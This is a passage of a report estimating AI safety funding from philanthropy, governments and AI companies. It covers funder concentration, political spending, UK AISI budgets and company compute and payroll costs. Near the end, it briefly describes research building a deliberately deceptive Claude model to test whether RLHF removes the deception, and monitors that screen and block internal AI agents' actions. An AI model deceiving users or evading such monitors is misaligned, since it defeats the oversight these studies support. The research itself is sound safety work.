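| Total ($ millions) | 111 | 566 | 1,852 |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 57% | 72% | 54% |
| Sum of squared shares | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Effective number of funders | 2.8 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

The mid-2026 edition of the Bulletin gives a share of 74% and an effective number of 1.8 for 2025, and a share of 56% and an effective number of 2.6 for 2026. The effective number for 2026 has since risen to 3.0 because Manifund cut its estimate for Longview and added money for several smaller funders.

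These calculations use series that are not directly comparable, and the 2026 column consists mostly of plans. The five funders with comparable figures for both 2024 and 2025 are a better guide to the trend. Among them, Coefficient's share rose from 67% to 77%, and the effective number of funders fell from 2.0 to 1.6. Concentration therefore probably increased in 2025, but by less than the table suggests.

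The fall in 2026 is less certain because it depends on other funders carrying out their plans. On the low estimate of about $1.5 billion for the year, Coefficient's share is 67% and the effective number is 2.1.

### The people behind the funds

Coefficient's AI money comes mostly from Moskovitz and Tuna, who have given away more than $5 billion to all causes, according to Observer. Coefficient's other donors in 2025 included Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and Lucy Southworth, who is married to Larry Page. Forbes India reports that these donors helped start two funds, one on lead poisoning and one on economic growth, so probably little of their money went to AI safety.

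Tallinn was the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) until Moskovitz joined him for the 2026 round. SFF publishes how much each man gave to each project. AI Impacts, which surveys researchers about the future of AI, was due to receive $112,000 from Tallinn and $239,000 from Moskovitz. Tallinn alone supplied the $1,305,000 for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Moving Moskovitz's $29 million from SFF's row to Coefficient's raises the couple's share of the 2026 total from 54% to about 56%. They also put money into Lightcone Commons, but even if they funded its entire first round, their share would be only 58%. The people behind the total can't be counted exactly, because Longview, Astralis and AISTOF move money for many donors without publishing how much each gave.

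Control over the money may be more concentrated than its ownership. Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios* describes a service that sends outside donors grant recommendations every month, quarter or year. The donors can pay through Coefficient or fund the recipients directly. Grants they fund directly may never appear in Coefficient's database, even though Coefficient recommended them.

### What the public record misses

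Coefficient looks more dominant than it is because many wealthy donors don't publish their grants. But its share for 2025 would fall below half only if other donors had given another $252 million that nobody counted, on top of the $157 million in the Bulletin.

Recipients' finances also suggest that Coefficient's dominance is real. One Coefficient grant supplied most of what FAR.AI raised in 2025, and *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes Redwood Research as running on a $36 million Coefficient grant. If large hidden donors were common, organizations like these would probably depend less on Coefficient.

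For 2026, a smaller additional sum from other donors, $148 million, would bring Coefficient's share below half, and that much could go unrecorded in several places.

Coefficient's own unpublished grants, by contrast, would raise its share. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* lists safety, political sensitivity and recipients' requests for privacy as reasons to leave a grant out. In 2023 the organization stopped naming most individual recipients but still listed the amounts.

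Open Philanthropy said then that it published almost all of its grants, whereas Coefficient Giving's July 2026 privacy policy says only that it publishes "many." The weaker wording may just be legal caution. Coefficient's public AI list for 2025 falls about 8% short of the total it reports for AI. Unpublished grants could explain the gap, but so could AI grants on its other list, for global catastrophic risks.

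Donor-advised funds hide much larger sums. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori have a foundation that reported $126 million of grants in 2024. Observer found that about $82 million of this went to Schwab Charitable, a donor-advised fund whose filings don't show where the couple's money ends up. That $82 million is almost three-quarters of McAleese's total for 2024. There is no sign that any of it went to AI safety, but an outsider can't rule it out.

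Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, oversees a $1 billion foundation that has no website. He is known to fund work on AI, including $10 million in 2017 for a fund on AI ethics and governance. That fund supported research on bias and accountability, which most estimates of AI safety funding leave out. An analyst who finds a hidden grant therefore still has to decide whether it counts as AI safety funding.

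A public database may also be incomplete. Inside Philanthropy gives the examples of Steve Ballmer, the former Microsoft chief executive, and the novelist MacKenzie Scott. Both publish searchable lists, but they give through private companies and donor-advised funds, so outsiders can't check whether the lists are complete.

Advisers such as Longview report total donations, so gifts from donors who use them are at least partly visible. Gifts by employees of AI companies are harder to see, and are probably the fastest-growing gap in the public record. Anthropic alone has about 5,300 employees, according to WFTV, and many of them own valuable shares. Their gifts to public charities will appear only in the charities' total income, without names and after the usual delay in tax returns.

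### Political spending in the 2026 elections

American political campaigns and committees must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), so the public can learn more about a researcher's gift to a candidate than about the same researcher's gift to a charity. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) names staff at OpenAI and Redwood Research among the donors in the 2026 elections. Political spending is therefore a useful test of how accurately the total can be worked out when records are good.

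Much of the money went through Public First, a network that supports candidates who favor stricter AI regulation. Its parent, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) lists three linked political action committees, one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both. All three are super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they act independently of the candidates. Their main opponent was Leading the Future, a network that supports lighter regulation and is backed by technology investors and OpenAI's president.

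Published counts of the pro-safety spending range from $28 million to more than $63 million. Fortune (2026) used the newsletter Transformer's tally of FEC filings. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports a later count by CNBC, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives Public First's own figure.

| Source | Period | $ millions | What it covers |
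|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune | To late June | 28 | Pro-safety PACs |
| Curi | To mid-October | 48 | Safety groups and individual donors |
| UA.News | To 20 October | 39 | Safety groups' spending on federal candidates |
| NDTV Profit | Whole election | 63+ | Public First only, by its own count |

The figures differ partly because they cover different dates, with the lowest also being the earliest, and partly because they count different things. Curi's figure stops slightly earlier than CNBC's but is $9 million higher, probably because it includes individual donors. Public First's figure covers the last two weeks of the campaign and may include gifts to other groups. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Public First gave $3 million in October to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI law.

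Transfers between the committees can also inflate a total. Citation Needed's tracker showed that by June the three super PACs had raised $12.9 million and spent $23.3 million. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported on new filings that explained part of the gap. Public First Action had given nearly $10 million that quarter to the super PAC that supported Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a congressional primary. That super PAC had also received money from one of its sister PACs. Adding up what every part of the network raised would count these transfers at least twice. Adding the $80 million that Public First Action says it raised to the network's election spending would also double-count money.

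The original donors are harder to trace. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports a $1 million gift from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The company has given Public First Action $40 million in two donations, but Anthropic (2026) says neither can be used to influence the election of any candidate. Several news articles assumed the first $20 million would pay for the super PACs, before Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported the restriction. An analyst who relied on those articles would have put $20 million in the wrong category.

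It is debatable whether election spending belongs in the total. One reason to include it is that laws can reduce severe risks, and most broad totals already count grants for policy advocacy. Election donations may also pay for work that foundations can't fund. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* encourages small donors to give partly because candidates and some partisan groups can't accept certain kinds of institutional money.

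The case against is that much of the money is only loosely connected to severe risks. Guardrails Alliance, a newer group that raised $11.7 million, also campaigns for workers' rights. One of Public First's main beneficiaries, Representative Valerie Foushee, promised to regulate chatbots, though another candidate it supported has proposed a law on testing AI systems for nuclear-related risks. Donors told Curi that they mainly feared industry money would silence candidates. That is a reasonable motive, but it means some of the spending went toward offsetting the industry's.

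Election spending is best left out of the main total and reported separately. Neither McAleese nor the Bulletin includes it, so adding it to 2026 alone would create another break in the series. Because it follows the election calendar, it would also raise the total in 2026 and probably lower it in 2027, even if nothing else changed. Anthropic's $40 million, however, pays for public education and policy work, so it fits a broad definition of AI safety funding, counted as company money.

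Including election spending would change estimates of total funding only slightly. Public First's $63 million would add 3.4% to the Bulletin's total for 2026 and lower Coefficient's share from 54% to 52%. Adding Anthropic's $40 million would bring the increase to 5.6%, assuming the two sums don't overlap. An estimate of policy funding alone would change much more, since $63 million is about 45% of what Coefficient's governance team directed in 2025.

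### One database and one change of plan

A single dominant funder makes the total easier to estimate in some ways. In 2025, Coefficient's two public lists covered almost three-quarters of the Bulletin's total. If Manifund overestimated every other funder by 20%, the total would be only $26 million too high, or about 5%. Most of an estimator's time is therefore best spent checking the dates, categories and durations of Coefficient's grants.

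The disadvantage is that any mistake or change at Coefficient affects the whole series. If it fell a quarter short of its $1 billion plan for 2026, the total would drop by $250 million, as much as Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation. Even one grant can change the total substantially. Observer describes the grant to Resolution as "up to" $160 million, which is more than McAleese counted for the whole field in 2024, though the final amount could be lower.

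A second large donor may not offer much protection, since Chen suspects that both Moskovitz and Tallinn have a lot of their wealth in AI. A fall in AI share prices could reduce both men's giving at once.

Estimators can show this dependence by publishing each total with and without Coefficient. Giving by the five funders with comparable figures rose 82% in 2025, but only 27% if Coefficient is excluded. All of that 27% increase came from Longview, as the other three together gave less than the year before.

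## Government budgets for AI safety

Governments budgeted roughly $140 million for AI safety in 2025, a little over a quarter of what philanthropic funders committed that year. More than three-quarters of the government money came from the UK. The estimate is rough because most official figures are multi-year announcements, some without dates, and they rarely show what agencies spent.

### The United Kingdom

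In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. McAleese lists its work as communication about AI risk, international coordination and regulation. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute later that year. In February 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology renamed it the AI Security Institute, or AISI (DSIT, 2025). AISI tests advanced models before companies release them, advises officials and pays for outside research.

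A 2026 study of AI safety's research directions and funders since 2005, published on the forum LessWrong, puts AISI's budget at about £50 million a year. The original £100 million was not a yearly budget and would have lasted about two years at that rate.

In its research plans, DSIT (2025) allocates AISI £66 million for the financial year to March 2026 and £60 million for each of the next four years. This is a 9% cut in cash terms, and inflation will make the real cut larger. According to a footnote, the money is for maintaining AISI's current operations.

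HM Treasury has since promised AISI an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), and Professional Security's *Budget comments* lists the same amount in the Budget that followed a few days later. The Treasury's announcement doesn't give a period. If the money is spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, AISI's budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. If it all arrives in one year, that year's budget would be £180 million and the other two would stay at £60 million.

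A UK government press release about the 2025 plans mixes annual budgets with multi-year totals. It lists the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) at £220 million a year, rising to £400 million, and AISI at £240 million, which is its total for four years. AISI therefore averages £60 million a year, about a quarter of ARIA's £220 million, although the list can make its budget look larger.

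ARIA funds research in many fields. Its main contribution to AI safety is Safeguarded AI, a program that seeks mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave. The LessWrong study lists it at £59 million. Assuming the money is spread over four years, that is about £15 million a year, or 8% of ARIA's budget for 2025/26. Counting ARIA's whole budget as AI safety spending would overstate the amount about twelvefold.

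Actual spending can also differ from the plan. In April 2025, DSIT allocated ARIA £184 million for the year (DSIT 2025). The department's accounts put ARIA's actual spending at £152 million (DSIT 2026), which is 17% less if the two figures cover the same costs. If AISI underspent by a similar proportion, it would have spent about £55 million of its £66 million.

AISI's own spending is harder to check. The accounts' breakdown of the department's £15.5 billion lists ARIA separately but not AISI. DSIT's spending request for 2026/27 doesn't list AISI separately either. It shows £220 million for ARIA and £1,207 million of "other costs", which may include AISI's money. The accounts do report that AISI had grown to over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models, so it is clearly spending a good part of its budget.

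The AI Security Institute gives out some of that budget as grants, and reports more than £15 million of grant funding. Its largest known program is the Alignment Project, a research fund that has raised over £27 million from all its contributors. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* describes the project at an earlier stage, when its backers included Canada's institute, ARIA, Schmidt Sciences and Amazon Web Services.

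The £27 million shouldn't be added to the other government budgets, because part of it is private money, AISI's share probably comes from its £66 million, and Canada's share probably comes from the Canadian institute's budget.

### Other countries

The American counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. The LessWrong study puts the center's 2024 budget at $10 million, about a ninth of AISI's budget for 2025/26.

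The NSF's safety program was the same size in 2023 and 2024, including Open Philanthropy's share. It was a small item for the agency, which spends about $1 billion a year on computer science. The study also counts $10 million in 2024 for a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) program that protects AI models against inputs designed to fool them. That work is useful for safety, but McAleese's definition might exclude it.

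The study's only figure for the European Union's AI Office is €9.08 million for evaluating AI models. The office's full budget must be larger because it also enforces the EU's AI Act, but only some of that enforcement work concerns severe risks.

Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years (about $7 million a year), and Australia promised A$29.9 million over four (about $5 million a year). Each annual amount is less than a single large Coefficient Giving grant. Japan, South Korea and Singapore also have institutes, but their costs are hard to separate because Japan's and South Korea's are part of larger public agencies and Singapore's is based at a university. The study has no figure for Singapore and doesn't include the other two. The totals here also omit all three, so the true government total is somewhat higher.

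The largest recent commitment outside Britain is C$300 million from Canada and Germany for LawZero, which is not a government institute. This could amount to between about C$50 million and C$150 million a year.

The table converts these sums at $1.34 to the pound, the rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (October 2026). The other rates come from the LessWrong study and are $1.08 to the euro, $0.73 to the Canadian dollar and $0.66 to the Australian dollar.

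| Program | Sum and period | Yearly equivalent | $ millions a year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce | £100m from 2023 | £50m, if over two years | 67 | Announced |
| UK AISI | £66m for 2025/26 | £66m | 88 | Budgeted |
| UK AISI | £240m for 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60m | 80 | Planned |
| UK AISI, October 2026 addition | £120m, no period | £40m, if over three years | 54 | Announced |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59m | £15m, if over four years | 20 | Announced |
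| US institute | $10m for 2024 | $10m | 10 | Announced |
| NSF safety program | $20m for 2023 and 2024 | $10m, including $2.5m of private money | 10 | Announced |
| DARPA program | $10m for 2024 | $10m | 10 | Budgeted |
| EU AI Office, evaluations | €9.08m, no period | €9.08m at most | 10 | Announced |
| Canada's institute | C$50m over five years | C$10m | 7 | Announced |
| Australia's institute | A$29.9m over four years | A$7.5m | 5 | Announced |
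| LawZero | C$300m, no schedule | C$50m to C$150m | 37 to 110 | Announced |

None of the rows shows actual spending. The only spending figure found for any of these bodies is ARIA's £152 million, which covers the whole agency.

The estimate of $140 million for 2025 combines AISI's £66 million with the yearly sums for Safeguarded AI, the EU, Canada, Australia and the American institute, whose budget I assume was unchanged from 2024. I left out LawZero because its payments may not have begun, and the NSF and DARPA programs because their figures stop in 2024. AISI accounts for 63% of the total, so an error in its budget matters much more than one in Australia's. If AISI spent £55 million, which is possible, instead of the planned £66 million, that would reduce the total by about $15 million.

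### Security money and general AI budgets

Governments often announce AI safety together with other kinds of security. The trade association techUK, in techUK's *Budget Bytes*, adds up more than £415 million for "AI security" in Britain's autumn 2026 package:

| Item | £ millions |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 |
| AISI | 120 |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 |
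| National Cyber Shield | 60 |
| Total | 415 |

AISI gets 29% of the £415 million package. Most of the rest pays for using AI to protect against other dangers. For example, the biosecurity initiative includes a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and the vulnerability center will use AI to find weaknesses in computer systems. Both could reduce the harm from misused AI, but they would be worth having even if every AI model were perfectly safe. Counting the whole package as AI safety funding would give a figure about three and a half times AISI's share.

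The laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. HM Treasury lists these credits separately from the public money. They are a gift from companies, which may spend much less than £200 million to provide them.

The £40 million National Agentic Security Unit is one of the harder items to classify. According to Professional Security, it will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. Preventing such incidents is a central aim of AI safety, so I would probably include the unit in a broad count once it is clear what its duties are and which years the money covers.

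The institutes' budgets raise the same problem on a smaller scale. The same office can write standards for testing ordinary business software and develop tests for dangerous capabilities, and neither Britain nor the United States publishes a breakdown of spending by type of risk. An institute's full budget is therefore an upper limit on its safety spending. It probably overstates that spending modestly for AISI, whose stated job is to understand the risks of advanced AI, and by more for an office that mainly writes standards or enforces general AI rules.

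General figures for government AI spending are much less accurate as measures of safety spending. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) found 1,743 US federal contracts between September 2023 and March 2026 with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. Agencies had legally committed $7.2 billion to these contracts, which could eventually be worth $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounts for about 99% of that potential value.

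The search doesn't separate safety from other spending, so it can't produce a safety total. If 1% of the $7.2 billion paid for safety work, that would be $72 million, seven times the 2024 figure for the American institute. But 1% is a guess, and 0.1% would be just as easy to defend. Denford and colleagues label the $7.2 billion as 2026, but it covers about two and a half years, which works out to roughly $2.8 billion a year.

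### University research

Governments also pay for AI safety research at universities, usually through grants and scholarships for computer science in general. McAleese's best guess was that universities do $1 million worth of AI safety research a year without support from effective altruist funders, within a range of $220,000 to $64 million.

The range is wide mainly because it is unclear which academics count as working on AI safety. McAleese thought that Open Philanthropy and similar funders paid for most of the academic groups he knew of, including CHAI at Berkeley. He left out those grants because the philanthropic totals already include them. The remaining academic funding is small if the field consists of a few specialist groups, and large if it includes people throughout computer science who study transparency or robustness.

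A second difficulty is deciding which costs to include. Universities teach mathematics and programming to people who later work on AI safety, and they maintain expensive campuses. When effective altruist funders pay for training and offices, estimators count that as AI safety funding. McAleese counted only research, a stricter standard than estimators usually apply to philanthropic grants.

His best guess of $1 million looks low. He assumes an employee costs twice their salary, so that amount would pay for five researchers who earn $100,000 each. More than 200 people list "AI safety" as an interest on Google Scholar. Many of them work at companies or nonprofits, and others rely on philanthropic grants, but it would be surprising if governments funded only five.

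Scholarships alone could add as much as McAleese's best guess of about $1 million. The NSF's graduate fellowships support about 2,000 students a year at a cost of about $98 million. If 20 of those students worked on AI safety, their fellowships would cost about $1 million.

The £117 million for British doctoral centers is a larger example. Divided equally among its seven priority areas, it would provide about £17 million for responsible and trustworthy AI, or £4.2 million ($5.6 million) a year over the four years of a typical studentship. But much of the research would concern reliability or fairness in ordinary uses of AI, so the amount for severe risks could easily be under $1 million a year.

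I would use a few million dollars a year for publicly funded university research and show McAleese's full range beside it. Adding the high estimate of $64 million would raise the 2025 government sum from about $140 million to $204 million, and most of the increase would be research that the other estimates in this report exclude.

### Did governments overtake philanthropy?

The LessWrong study claims that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Its author built a table of 323 events from 2005 to mid-2026, with a source for each. The table contains 79 grants worth $763.6 million. Sorted by type of funder, they add up as follows:

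| Type of funder | $ millions |
|---|---|
| Philanthropy | 415 |
| Governments | 339 |
| AI companies' joint safety fund | 9 |
| Total | 764 |

By the study's figures, philanthropy still provided more money than governments over the whole period. The study compares governments mainly with Open Philanthropy, which this table lists at $177 million, or $162 million less than governments. The author also collected Open Philanthropy's annual totals up to 2024, which add up to $304.5 million. Using that total reduces the governments' lead over Open Philanthropy to about $35 million.

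The method also favors governments because a few announcements cover most of what they have promised, while philanthropy consists of thousands of grants, many of them small. The LTFF alone made more than 820 grants, over ten times as many as the study's table lists for all funders combined. Using annual totals for some funders reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

The study's largest government entry is $159 million for AISI and the taskforce. This appears to be the original £100 million plus all £27 million of the Alignment Project, converted at $1.25 to the pound. The £27 million includes $7.5 million from OpenAI and other private contributions. The study's NSF figure also includes $5 million from Open Philanthropy. The study flags both overlaps but leaves them in its totals.

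The same entry also leaves out a lot of government money. AISI's annual budgets since the taskforce appear in the study only as background, because the author keeps organizations' budgets separate from grants. The entry therefore omits AISI's £66 million budget for 2025/26, even though that figure is better evidence of yearly funding than a launch announcement.

A better test compares yearly amounts. The government figures below spread each multi-year sum over its period, using the assumptions in the table of programs, and exclude Open Philanthropy's share of the NSF program. The narrow private figures mostly count technical research, and the broad ones add security, field-building and policy. In millions of dollars:

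| Year | Governments | Private, narrow | Private, broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 75 | 80 | not available |
| 2024 | 122 | 88 | 193 |
| 2025 | 140 | 224 | 510 |
| 2026 | 170 to 240 | not available | 1,500 to 1,850 |

Whether governments outspent the three main private funders in 2023 depends on how the taskforce's £100 million is counted. Counting it all in 2023, when it was announced, puts governments well ahead of the private funders, who gave about $80 million between them. Spreading it over two years makes the totals about equal. Government spending in 2023 was probably lower than either method gives, since the taskforce started in April and had to hire its staff first.

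The claim is more plausible for 2024. The government total was about $34 million higher than the narrow private total, if Safeguarded AI and Canada's institute were already spending at their average rates. But AISI and the other institutes do policy, security and standards work, so the broad private total is the fairer comparison. By that measure, philanthropic funding exceeded government funding by about $70 million.

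Philanthropic funding was well ahead of government funding by 2025. The broad estimate of philanthropic funding was more than three and a half times the government figure, and even the narrow estimate was 60% higher. If every government grant in the study, including those from 2023 and 2024, were counted in 2025, the government total would be only $339 million, against about $510 million from philanthropy. The study could not have shown this, because its data end in June 2026 and Coefficient Giving did not report its 2025 total for AI until September.

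This comparison is imperfect because government budgets are close to annual spending, while the private figures are commitments that often last several years. Spreading Coefficient's commitments over three years, as in the earlier calculations, lowers the broad private total for 2025 to about $350 million, which is still two and a half times the government figure. This total is probably a little low because the only figure available for Coefficient's 2023 grants uses the narrow definition.

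The gap is likely to widen in 2026. The government range in the table includes LawZero but none of AISI's additional £120 million, which is unlikely to pay for much work before 2027. Even if governments spent all of LawZero's C$300 million and AISI's £120 million in 2026, on top of their other programs, government spending would total about $510 million, roughly a third of the low estimate for philanthropic commitments that year.

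## Safety spending inside AI companies

No AI company appears to have published an audited figure for its safety spending. The best-known estimate, by McAleese, is that four companies' safety teams cost $32 million in 2023. This estimate covers little besides staff. In September 2026, Anthropic published the share of its research computing that goes to safety. Based on that share, Anthropic alone now appears to spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on computing for safety work.

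These figures are for work that companies do themselves. They leave out the charitable pledges of Anthropic's founders and grants to outsiders, such as the credits of up to $50,000 offered in Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026).

### The 2023 payroll model

An imputed safety budget is an outsider's estimate built up from staff costs:

*safety budget = safety staff × gross salary × overhead multiplier*

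Payroll taxes and benefits typically add about 30% to a salary, and other overheads add more. McAleese multiplies salaries by 2 to account for these costs, which is between the ratios he found for MIRI (1.6) and Redwood Research (3.3). With that multiplier, five researchers who earn $290,000 each would cost $2.9 million a year.

One estimate is based on what it would cost to fund the companies' safety teams if they were nonprofits like MIRI or Redwood. This makes it easy to compare with grants, but a company may spend much more on the same people than a nonprofit could.

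In the table, the middle estimate is the midpoint of each team's range multiplied by the cost per person. The last column is McAleese's own range.

| Company | All staff | Safety staff | Median salary | Cost per person | Middle estimate ($ millions) | McAleese's range ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 1,722 | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | 5.0 | 1.6–15 |
| OpenAI | 1,268 | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | 7.5 | 2.9–20 |
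| Anthropic | 164 | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | 15.0 | 6.2–32 |
| Conjecture | 21 | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | 3.0 | 1.2–5.5 |
| Total | 3,175 | 25–95 | | | 30.5 | 19–54 |

The middle estimates add up to $30.5 million, close to McAleese's $32 million. Anthropic accounts for about half of the money but only 5% of the staff, so the total depends heavily on how many of its 164 employees McAleese counts as safety researchers.

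McAleese's combined range for the four companies is narrower than the sum of their separate ranges, which would be about $12 million to $73 million. He built the model in Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool that draws a random value from each range, adds them up, and repeats this thousands of times. A single draw rarely gives low values, or high values, for all four teams, so the extremes mostly cancel. The narrower range is reasonable if the errors in the four estimates are independent. If he undercounted every team for the same reason, such as safety researchers often having ordinary engineering job titles, the true figure could easily be above $54 million.

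The Anthropic row also has a small inconsistency. Twice $360,000 is $720,000, but McAleese used $600,000. Using $720,000 would add $3 million to the total.

The choice of multiplier matters more. At the midpoints, the four companies had 60 safety staff who earned about $16.6 million in total. Multiplying that by MIRI's ratio gives $27 million, by 2 gives $33 million, and by Redwood's ratio gives $55 million. Redwood is arguably the better model for a company's safety team because it does experimental work. $32 million therefore looks low on McAleese's own evidence, though a ratio from one small nonprofit could reflect costs that an AI company wouldn't have.

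### Larger teams and higher pay

The 2023 figures are now badly out of date. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the prospectus for the company's stock market listing. That is 32 times the number in McAleese's table.

The prospectus figure covers all employees, including salespeople and lawyers, and companies rarely publish the size of their safety teams. One way to get a rough range is to assume that safety staff are still the same share of the company as in 2023. McAleese's range of 10 to 40 safety staff was between 6% and 24% of Anthropic's employees that year. The same shares would be about 320 to 1,290 people today.

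Pay has probably risen too, though the jobs worth millions of dollars a year that Coefficient Giving mentions are the top of the market, not the median. The table shows how the cost of Anthropic's team, in millions of dollars a year, would change with its size and the cost per person:

| Safety staff | $600,000 each | $1 million each | $2 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (midpoint for 2023) | 15 | 25 | 50 |
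| 100 | 60 | 100 | 200 |
| 320 (6% of staff) | 192 | 320 | 640 |
| 1,290 (24% of staff) | 774 | 1,290 | 2,580 |

The last row is probably far too high. Anthropic was mainly a research company in 2023, but it now needs staff to sell to and support its many business customers, so the safety share of its staff has most likely fallen. Even a safety team of 100, at the 2023 cost per person, would cost almost twice McAleese's total for all four companies.

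A fixed multiplier also becomes less accurate as pay rises, because doubling someone's salary doesn't double the cost of their desk or health insurance. If a researcher's pay rises from $360,000 to $1 million, a multiplier of 2 raises the estimated total cost from $720,000 to $2 million. If the overheads stay at $360,000, the total is $1.36 million.

Employees of AI companies often receive a large part of their pay in company stock. A model based on gross salaries may leave this out and so underestimate safety spending. An estimator who includes stock has to choose between its value when the company granted it and its current value, which can be many times higher.

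### The missing computing bill

Computing is the largest omission. McAleese's estimate of $600,000 per Anthropic researcher leaves $132,000 after salary and benefits for office space, travel, events and computing. He said the estimate was probably conservative, because he expected companies to spend much more on computing than nonprofits like Redwood do.

The payroll method can miss large computing costs, as Anthropic's prospectus shows. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, about 58% of its operating expenses. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* gives a figure of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026.

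If safety work used 1% of that computing, it would have cost about $90 million in six months, nearly three times McAleese's estimate for the staff of four companies over a year. The 1% is hypothetical, and the full computing bill includes running Claude for customers as well as research.

The comparison will soon become more lopsided. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the terms of a single computing deal, with SpaceXAI, that will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. One percent of one month's payment would be $31 million.

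Safety spending can also rise simply because a company spends more on computing. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was 3.8 times the $2.33 billion it spent in the first half of 2025. A company with the same bills that gave 1% of its computing to safety in both periods would have increased its safety spending from $23 million to $90 million without making safety any more of a priority. Percentages are therefore better for judging how much a company cares about safety, though dollar figures are better for comparing companies with philanthropy.

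The computing used for safety is also hard to price. The simplest choice is what the company paid for it. But Anthropic told investors that the supply of computing would be the main limit on its future growth, so computing used for safety could otherwise earn revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or $1.82 for every dollar it spent on computing. At that average rate, moving $90 million of computing from customers to safety research would cost it about $160 million in sales, though its accounts would show only the $90 million.

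In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a company that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. Extra computing for safety has to come from the other two uses. Taking it from customers reduces the service they get now, while taking it from capability research delays better models and the services they would provide. If customers would gain enough from the finished technology, taking the computing from them does less harm. Otherwise, it makes sense to take some from capability research as well.

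Gan also estimates that, in one version of the model, moving computing from customers to safety early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51%. Both the 75% and the rate at which safety research reduces risk are assumptions, so this isn't evidence of what a dollar of safety computing achieves. The model is more useful for showing that the cost of the same computing can vary greatly depending on what a company gives up for it.

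The price paid is still the better choice for estimates of annual funding. Philanthropic totals don't include what donors could have earned by investing the money instead, so company figures that included lost sales would be hard to compare with them.

### Work that serves both safety and the product

An estimator with full access to a company's accounts would still have to decide which costs count as safety spending, because many activities make a model safer and also help the company sell it.

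Preference training is the most familiar example. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and the developer uses those judgments to train the model to give answers people prefer. McAleese lists OpenAI's invention of RLHF among the companies' contributions to safety. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described it as a very common method for training language models. RLHF makes models less likely to give harmful answers, but also more helpful and pleasant to use. Any company selling a chatbot would pay for those improvements, so counting all preference training as safety spending would include routine product development.

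The same article describes a much clearer case. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was trying to build a version of Claude that deceived its users, to find out whether RLHF would remove the deception. Nobody would buy such a model, so the extra training it needed was a safety cost. The cost of training the original Claude shouldn't be counted, because Anthropic would have paid it anyway. Anthropic's leaders argue that safety research requires building advanced models, but an estimator who counted the cost of building them for that reason would class most of the company's spending as safety.

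Misuse classifiers check customers' requests or the model's answers for signs of activities such as weapons development. They reduce the chance of severe harm, and they also protect the company's reputation and allow it to sell a model that might otherwise be too dangerous to release. Since they run whenever customers use the model, spending on them rises with sales, even if the classifiers stay the same.

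*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies report the computing used for classifiers separately from the computing used for research. In a hypothetical report, classifiers use 4% of a company's computing, and research that doesn't improve capabilities uses another 4%. Counting classifiers as safety would therefore double the safety share from 4% to 8%. Real companies' figures may differ a lot, but separate reporting would let readers decide whether to include classifiers.

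Agent monitoring is harder to classify. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. A monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out. That month, it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that a second system reviews the agents' records afterwards, and that about 50 high-priority cases a week go to human reviewers.

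Many safety researchers want companies to catch agents that misbehave, but a monitor that stops an agent from deleting the wrong files is also ordinary quality control. Monitoring may also speed up capability research, since it would be reckless for a company to let 30,000 agents work with so little human attention without it. Research into better monitoring methods belongs in a narrow count of safety spending, while the daily cost of running the monitors fits better in a broad one.

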